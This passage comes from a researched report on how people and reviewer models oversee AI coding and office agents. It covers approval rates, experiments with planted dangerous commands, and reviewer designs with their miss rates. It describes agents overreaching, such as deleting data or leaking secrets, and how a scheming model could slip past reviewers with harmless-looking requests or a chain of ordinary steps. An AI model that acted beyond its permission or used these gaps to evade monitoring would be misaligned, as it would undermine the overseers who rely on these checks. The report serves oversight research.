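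Some office tasks already ran with little direction. Claude scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy, or how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6, those that watched email for urgent business messages 7.5, and those that retrieved patients' medical records 3.2. The lower score for medical records is reassuring, but Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, and some of the calls may have come from tests.

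### What developers say about agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant survey outside coding, describes more cautious use of agents. It surveyed people who build agents and identified 86 systems in use or on trial, most commonly in finance, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 systems whose developers reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% took at most 10 and 47% took fewer than five.

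The researchers also studied 20 deployments through interviews. Sixteen followed a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting the model plan freely. One agent always looked up insurance coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. In another deployment, the agent recommended fixes for running software and engineers carried them out. That is a strong human check because no fix is made unless an engineer makes it.

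The 68% doesn't show how common such arrangements are. It counts a person as "intervening" after eight steps whether they read a finished report or approve a payment. An agent could also send an email on its third step, before handing over to a person on its sixth. The survey relied on developers' own descriptions, and the researchers recruited them through AI events, an online course and professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey data end in October 2025 and the data for the whole study end in November, and agents have become much more capable since then.

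### Browser and office agents

The best public source on agents that operate a web browser or run office processes is a catalogue of products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and rates each one's autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes.

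Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, while the five browser agents operated at levels 4 and 5. Four agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun.

Staufer and colleagues place office agents at levels 1 and 2 during setup, when an employee chooses what will start the agent and what it may do. Once running, the agent may operate at levels 3 to 5. An incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody watching. Breeze, from the business software company HubSpot, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop Breeze or three of the other agents once they were running.

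The catalogue is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved. Hands-on testing can give a different answer, as it did for ChatGPT's agent mode. Staufer and colleagues record that it requires approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. But *How Agents Ask for Permission*, which appeared in July 2026, reports that its testers couldn't set a permission policy for the agent's remote browser and that users couldn't approve or deny the agent's actions there. The product may have changed between the two studies, or the testers may not have tried to buy anything.

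Product catalogues also go out of date quickly. The index lists terminal-based coding agents as requiring explicit confirmation for file edits and commands, but Claude Code no longer starts that way by default.

### Where no figures exist

No public usage logs appear to show how often customer-service, browser or office agents ask a person before acting. The index shows which approvals a product offers, but not how many customers leave them on. A company whose agent issues refunds could count how many refunds an employee saw before they went out, but such counts are not public.

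Headless runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt, are another large gap in the data. Anthropic's June study of coding covered about 400,000 interactive sessions and excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Kiro's sample and Anthropic's figures on auto-approve and bypass mode are also limited to interactive sessions. The share of all agent actions that a person sees must therefore be lower than in the interactive figures, but nobody has published how much lower.

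No company has published the share of dangerous actions that a person saw in time to refuse. Anthropic may be able to approximate it with data it already has, because it classified the same API calls for both irreversibility and human involvement. Its February post reports the two results separately, so it doesn't show how many of the about 8,000 sampled calls that appeared irreversible involved a person.

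## When people are asked, do they stop dangerous actions?

Companies that log answers to permission prompts find that users approve nearly all of them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, a figure that Salerno and colleagues also cite. By August Anthropic was reporting 97%. Kiro's users approved 97.1% of requests in the week that Giri and Raina sampled.

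### What an approval rate can tell us

Users may have been careful despite these high approval rates, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. A careful user can have the same approval rate as a careless one, or even a higher one. If only 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who refuses exactly those 5 has an approval rate of 99.5%.

People also refuse requests for reasons other than danger. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. 34% said they had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, and some of those refusals are probably meant to redirect the agent rather than to stop a dangerous action.

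Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval. This shows that users aren't approving everything on reflex. But a plan describes work the user cares about in ordinary language, and it arrives before any of the work is done, when changes are easy. A plan can easily be wrong for the user without being dangerous. Even perfectly attentive users would reject far more plans than commands, so we can't infer from the gap how much attention users gave the commands.

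The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have started proposing better commands. The mix of users may also have changed, since people who disliked prompts could switch them off and drop out of the count.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters knew which prompt was dangerous. Partway through a coding session, each of the 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one.

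Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. With a sample this large, chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's reviewer model, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer model blocked it | Reviewer model allowed it | Total |
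|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to what the model caught. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed (about 5%), so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more earlier prompts they refused about 5%. Psychologists call this habituation, when people respond less and less to a signal that keeps repeating with no consequence. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, which is only slightly lower. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, but if they refused those at close to 3% too, the danger of a command was hardly affecting their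 answers by that stage.

Some of the decline may come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Habituation can't be the main explanation, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Showing far fewer prompts would therefore not have fixed most of the problem.

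### An artificial setting and an interested company

The testers had little to lose, since they could reasonably have assumed that a company running a study wouldn't let them destroy anything. Knowing they were being evaluated may also have made some of them more careful and others keener to finish the task.

Earlier research on web browsers suggests that such settings make people look more careless than they are. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of the warnings browsers show when they can't confirm a website's identity. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through such a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later experiment by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they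 felt safe there or wanted to complete the task.

Developers at work may therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if they refused three times as often as the testers, they would still approve 59% of them, so the prompt would not be a reliable safeguard.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the post announcing that a reviewer model would replace most prompts by default. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu, who told an audience the month before that auto mode was far safer than "the average human reviewer" for the main risks, and that the evaluations would come out in the following weeks. Anthropic's staff had probably seen the results by then, so the claim isn't suspicious in itself. The bigger problem is that the post doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' programming experience, so outsiders can't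 judge how many testers could have recognised the danger.

According to the post, among real coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval than in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### A day with an assistant

Yan ran a very different experiment in August 2026, in which people did much better. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

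Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- One group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreach.
- A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had passed on to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9%.
- A third group first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked about 40%.

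The people asked to approve each action let 94.1% of the necessary ones through, so they weren't just refusing a lot. They could clearly tell necessary actions from dangerous ones much of the time.

It is a little surprising that the second group did no better than people who had to answer all 18 prompts, since a model had removed eight harmless ones for them. The gap of about six points may well be due to chance, as the groups had 34 and 44 people. Still, the result does not support the idea that removing a few easy questions makes people pay more attention to the hard ones.

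The rules worked poorly because most of them only prompted the participant to decide. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The table shows the share of people who refused each overreaching action when asked. The last column covers only people whose own rule was "ask".

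| Overreaching action | Approving everything | After a model's screening | Under their own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 64% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 70% | 52% |
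| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |

People who had written rules may have refused less because the most cautious had chosen "never" and so were not asked. That could matter for private information, where 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", but it can't explain the results for spending, where 31 chose "ask". Even if the other four would all have refused the insurance, the refusal rate would have been only 46%, against 65% among people who had to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data aren't enough to tell, and the three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

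Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Almost everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, though nobody had asked it to. The clearer failures are cases where people contradicted themselves. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle examples of each kind of action. Of the 35 people in the group with rules, 17 later approved at least one overreaching action of a kind they had said the assistant should never take on its own. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without much thought.

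### Why did one group catch 14% and another 60%?

The two experiments differ in almost every way that could matter.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved everything |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Their job | A coding task | Supervising the assistant |
| Bad actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Prompts | Sometimes more than 50 | 18 |
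| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description of the action |
| Share of bad actions refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The number of prompts probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, far below 59.6%.

The wording seems more important. Yan's participants read sentences anybody can understand, such as "Read your private messages", with the tool's technical name hidden behind an icon. A raw command, like the `find` line in the log-file example, takes effort to interpret, and a less experienced tester may not be able to.

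How people respond to a prompt also depends on their task. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". For someone writing code, a prompt interrupts the job, and the easiest way to get back to work is to approve it.

Bad actions also made up more than a third of the prompts in Yan's simulated day, so participants had good reason to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt among ordinary ones, which is much closer to what developers face at work.

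Finally, the experiments tested different kinds of actions. Most people already have opinions about strangers reading their messages or spending their money, which they can apply without training. In Yan's experiment, refusals ranged from 12% for the phone call to 79% for the public post, so the choice of actions can greatly change the overall figure. Without the phone call, the people asked to approve every action would have blocked about 68% of the overreach.

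Neither experiment varied these things one at a time. A better test would show developers the same dangerous action as a raw command or as a plain sentence, after 5 prompts or after 50. Until someone runs that test, 59.6% is best read as what people can manage when the question is clear and answering it is their only task. Anthropic's 13.6% comes from conditions closer to those in which people use coding agents, though the reservations above about its testers still apply.

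### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers' own accounts suggest that the problem isn't general carelessness. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference too small to rule out chance.

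Of the seven types of action in the survey, developers were least careful about letting an agent reach the internet or connected services, which 36% often approved without close review. They were most careful about passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved access to these without close review. Skipping close review is sometimes sensible, since looking up a page of documentation rarely needs much thought, but it is harder to defend when an agent requests access to a password file.

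Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It's also possible that careful people tend both to inspect diffs and to refuse dangerous requests.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone probably doesn't explain it. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could physically hurt someone, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.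 A survey can't show why, and developers who know the risks may also be more honest about their habits.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted to becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee who reads each request called it "exhausting".

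Of these practitioners, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This selective attention depends on people reliably noticing which requests are risky or unexpected. Anthropic's testers mostly didn't notice the dangerous command, even though it should have been both unexpected and alarming. People may skim too quickly to see that a request needs a closer look.

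### Looking without finding

Studies of how people check an agent's finished work show that attention alone isn't enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wore eye-tracking glasses while using a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code.

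Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests, so most of the failures happened despite some extra checking. But that checking was often general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges but ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

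Only 35 of the 71 attempts produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In 79% of the cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The gaze data did not reliably separate those who found a defect from those who missed it. Time spent was a better indicator, with people averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

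Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that caution fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, it is a problem for permission prompts, because a dangerous request may follow hundreds of harmless ones.

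The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. A permission prompt rarely gives this kind of feedback, because a user who approves a harmful command may not find out for days, if ever.

A better display might help people stop dangerous actions. Many agents show a trace, which is a running record of their actions and the reasons given for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft, of traces from an agent that worked in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

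In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant, ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the trace that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

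The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The flowchart tended to reassure people, who said they accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. However, the tasks also differed between displays, so the difference may not be due to the displays alone.

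For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist, with links to the supporting evidence. People who spotted an error did so in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%, but with only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. A display that makes people more confident in their mistakes would be dangerous in an approval screen, particularly if the agent supplies the explanation.

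### Warnings that people heeded

People heed some kinds of warnings most of the time. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox during normal browsing in May and June 2013. When the browser warned of malicious software or a fake site built to steal passwords, users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the time.

Warnings about a site's identity had much more mixed results. Users clicked through 33% of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Design may explain part of this difference, since bypassing the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

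The warnings about malicious sites were also almost always right. Identity warnings often appeared because a harmless site was badly set up, so users had good reason to doubt them. Users have even more reason to doubt permission prompts, which appear whether or not anything is wrong and nearly always interrupt an action the user wants. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often, and that technically skilled users ignored warnings more. Both findings are discouraging for coding agents.

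More recent work with browser agents suggests that a rare prompt at an important moment can still get people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share their data. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order.

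People supervising an agent avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often than people who used the sites alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. Much of the improvement came from stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, a crude but useful safeguard. But supervisors tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, and they noticed fewer of the tricks elsewhere on the page. One said of a product, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A confirmation prompt for that purchase would have shown the product and the price, but not the better options that the agent had passed over.

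### Two sums

Kiro's figures allow a simple estimate of how often a user turns an action down. Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, and users refused 2.9% of those requests:

**15.8% × 2.9% ≈ 0.46%**

Out of 10,000 tool calls, Kiro would ask for approval about 1,580 times and the user would refuse about 46 times. These estimates can be combined because both percentages come from the same week of interactive terminal sessions. The calculation counts every unapproved request as a refusal, although some users may have closed the program without answering. It leaves out actions that users stopped by interrupting the agent. It also doesn't show how many dangerous actions users stopped, since the 46 refusals could include all of the dangerous calls or none of them.

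The more interesting sum concerns dangerous commands, and it needs much bolder assumptions. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which leaves 75% in which a person might have seen a prompt. If people refused dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, then

**75% shown × 13.6% refused ≈ 10% stopped**

On this estimate, the human check let through about nine out of ten dangerous commands. It rests on the following assumptions:

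- Every dangerous command outside bypass mode led to a prompt. This is certainly too generous, because allow rules and other modes also removed prompts. A lower share would bring the 10% down.
- No dangerous command in bypass mode led to a prompt. This is nearly true, apart from a few drastic deletions.
- Dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions. If sessions in bypass mode were longer or riskier, the true figure is below 10%.
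- Sessions stayed in the mode in which they started. Users could switch in either direction.
- Developers at work refused dangerous commands at the testers' rate. They may well have done better with their own files at stake, which would raise the figure.

Changing the assumptions shows which ones matter most:

| Share of dangerous commands shown to a person | Share of those refused | Share stopped |
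|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13.6%, the testers' average | 10% |
| 75% | 17%, the testers early in a session | 13% |
| 75% | 5%, the testers after 50 prompts | 4% |
| 50% | 13.6%, the testers' average | 7% |
| 75% | 59.6%, Yan's participants who approved everything | 45% |

The last row is very optimistic because it assumes developers read shell commands as well as Yan's participants read plain sentences. Even then, more than half of the dangerous commands would have gone through. With 75% shown, a quarter would still have gone through even if developers had caught every dangerous command they saw.

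## What replaces the person's approval, and how well does it work?

In coding assistants, the main replacement for the person's approval is another model. Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review and Kiro's "Approve for me" send some of the agent's proposed actions to a reviewer model, which allows or blocks each one before it runs. Many teams also rely on somebody to read the finished code before it is added to the project.

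### Which actions reach the reviewer in auto mode

Suppose a user in auto mode types "delete the old log files", and the model returns the same `find` command as before. Stored rules still apply first. Most file reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder skip the review. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it exempted these edits because the user can inspect them later through version control. The reviewer handles everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and changes outside the project. The `find` command deletes files through the shell, so it goes to the reviewer.

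The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It also receives the project's file of standing instructions, according to Anthropic's current settings guide, *permission modes*. It doesn't receive the output of earlier commands or anything Claude wrote to the user, such as "I'll delete logs that haven't changed in 30 days".

Anthropic removes Claude's words from what the reviewer sees because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the deletion. It also removes command output because prompt injections usually arrive there. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that received both was worse at spotting overreach. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

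This design leaves the reviewer without some of the facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether that name came from a real list of jobs or the model made it up. Anthropic has since supplied one of these missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks the state of the project's files and passes the result to the reviewer.

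### How the reviewer reads permission

The reviewer's written instructions include a long list of actions to block by default. One entry covers permanently destroying files that existed before the session began, as the user's logs did.

A user's request can lift many of these blocks, but only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. Telling Claude "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user hasn't named the branch. The log-file request is borderline by this standard because the user asked for a deletion and named the logs, but the model supplied the 30-day figure.

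Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer treats this as a reason to block, even if the default rules would allow the push. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to make room for new text, and the limit is lost if the message that set it is removed. A deny rule is safer because the harness stores it outside the conversation.

### Two stages, and what happens after a block

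Anthropic's review has a fast stage and a slow one. In the fast stage, the reviewer is instructed to block the action if in doubt, and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. If it flags the action, a second call sends the same text with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

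When the second stage also blocks the action, the harness sends Claude the reason, and Claude can try something safer. After repeated blocks, an interactive session returns to permission prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

This return to the user helps when the agent and the reviewer are stuck. It does not stop a dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly allows, because that action runs without being blocked.

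When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's instructions can look like a user's request even if no user asked for the work. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the second agent starts. It also checks the completed work, but by then it can only attach a warning to the report.

### What the March tests found

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It collected the overreach cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

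| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable but less safe. With the first stage alone, Claude Code would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The second stage cut that to about 40, but let through roughly a tenth of the real overreach that the first stage would have stopped.

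Even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are overreach. At the March rates, the reviewer would correctly block about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable when the agent only has to retry once after a false alarm. It would be a bigger problem if each false alarm interrupted a person, who might soon learn to ignore the alerts.

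The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from real overreach, but it is imprecise. It represents about nine misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to detect too. Anthropic adjusted the first stage using what appear to be the same cases, which would tend to make the results look better than they would on new ones.

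In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, it would accept a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force push. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions to fix this but found no change worth its side effects. The difficulty of judging permission may explain why the reviewer did somewhat better in the experiment with paid testers, where it blocked 89% of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often resembles something the user did ask for.

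Anthropic called auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action. That seems right, though the evidence in the previous section suggests that few people check so carefully. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so its current miss rate may be lower.

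### Why the comparison of flagged sessions is not a randomised trial

In August, Anthropic reported results from real coding sessions in May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent did, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

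Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. The difference held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Users chose which sessions ran in auto mode, so the two groups may have involved different people doing different work. Random assignment would have made the groups similar on average. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally would have put the riskiest work in the manual group. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because people leave auto mode running for longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm.

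The flagging could also skew the comparison. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 60 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, but auto mode would look more than twice as safe. Something like this could happen if the systems flag dangerous attempts that the reviewer then blocks. Outsiders can't rule it out because Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions in each mode the systems flagged.

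The result is still some evidence, because it comes from real work and agrees with the tester experiment, in which people and the reviewer judged the same commands. But to estimate the difference fairly, Anthropic would have to assign willing users to a mode at random and then look for harm in all their sessions, not only the flagged ones.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Outside companies have tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a project was public. Apollo retested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including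 those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves.

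The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a rate about two-thirds lower. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions required such a request. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

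The reviewer approved 99% of the requests, but that figure, like people's approval rates, doesn't show how carefully it chose.

To measure that, OpenAI built synthetic cases of overreach, such as sending data where the user hadn't intended or weakening a security setting. The reviewer denied 90.3% of them. The 9.7% it missed isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because synthetic cases may be more obvious than real ones. On synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files, the reviewer denied 99.3%. The rate dropped to 90.2% when OpenAI included attacks that destroyed or altered data, but OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious.

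These rates apply only to actions that reach the reviewer, so the system's protection depends on where the user or employer sets the sandbox's limits.

OpenAI also gives its reviewer different information than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer gets the agent's messages to the user and relevant command output, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It should therefore be better able to check whether "job abc123" exists, but it is exposed to text that Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

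When the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and may deny it again.

### A model that hides its intent

OpenAI warns that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". A scheming model pursues a goal of its own and strategically hides it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. OpenAI's testers also found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

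Anthropic is a little more hopeful. It says it doesn't currently see models pursuing hidden goals in practice, and points out that its reviewer judges actions without reading the agent's reasoning. The reviewer could therefore still catch a model that hid its reasons if the model tried something on the list of blocked actions. But this helps only when an individual action looks wrong. A model that pursued a hidden goal through a series of ordinary-looking steps could pass either company's reviewer. Both companies point to other methods for that problem, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

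### Kiro's "Approve for me"

Kiro's reviewer can also ask the user when it isn't sure. In the one-week sample from inside Amazon, Giri and Raina report that it handled roughly 97% of the actions it considered without asking anyone, passed about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The median review took less than a second. The figures don't include a miss rate, so we can't tell how many of the actions that ran were dangerous.

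| Reviewer | What it considers | When a person comes back in | Published miss rate for overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Most commands and network requests, and changes outside the project | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Codex, Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | When the agent stops to ask, or after repeated denials | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
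| Kiro, "Approve for me" | Actions that no stored rule covers | When the reviewer is unsure, or after 3 steps in a row with a block | None |

Referring uncertain cases to the user is a sensible design, particularly because Anthropic's reviewer often misjudged what the user had agreed to, which the user can clarify. It works only if the reviewer can identify uncertain cases, and Amazon hasn't published a test of that.

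### What a finished code change leaves out

Developers can also check an agent's work after it finishes. On most teams, someone reads the diff in a pull request before merging the change.

A diff shows the changes to the project's files, but not what else the agent did. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent corrects two lines of code, but it also deletes a test database to free up space, opens a file of passwords and sends an error report containing customers' names to an outside website. The pull request shows only the two corrected lines, so even a careful reviewer could correctly approve them and not know about the other actions.

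A reviewer who found out would still be too late to prevent any of it. Someone could restore the database from a backup, if one exists. A leaked password can't be made secret again, though the team can replace it once they know about the leak. A log of the agent's commands would help them find out, but a pull request doesn't normally include one.

Reading the diff works as a human check on what the new code will do later. If an agent writes a program that would delete inactive customers' accounts, a reviewer can refuse to merge it before it reaches the live system. That protects the accounts as long as the agent hasn't already run the program itself. Reviewing the diff can't make up for a permission prompt that nobody saw, because the prompt covers actions the agent takes while it is working.

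### How many agent-written changes does a person review?

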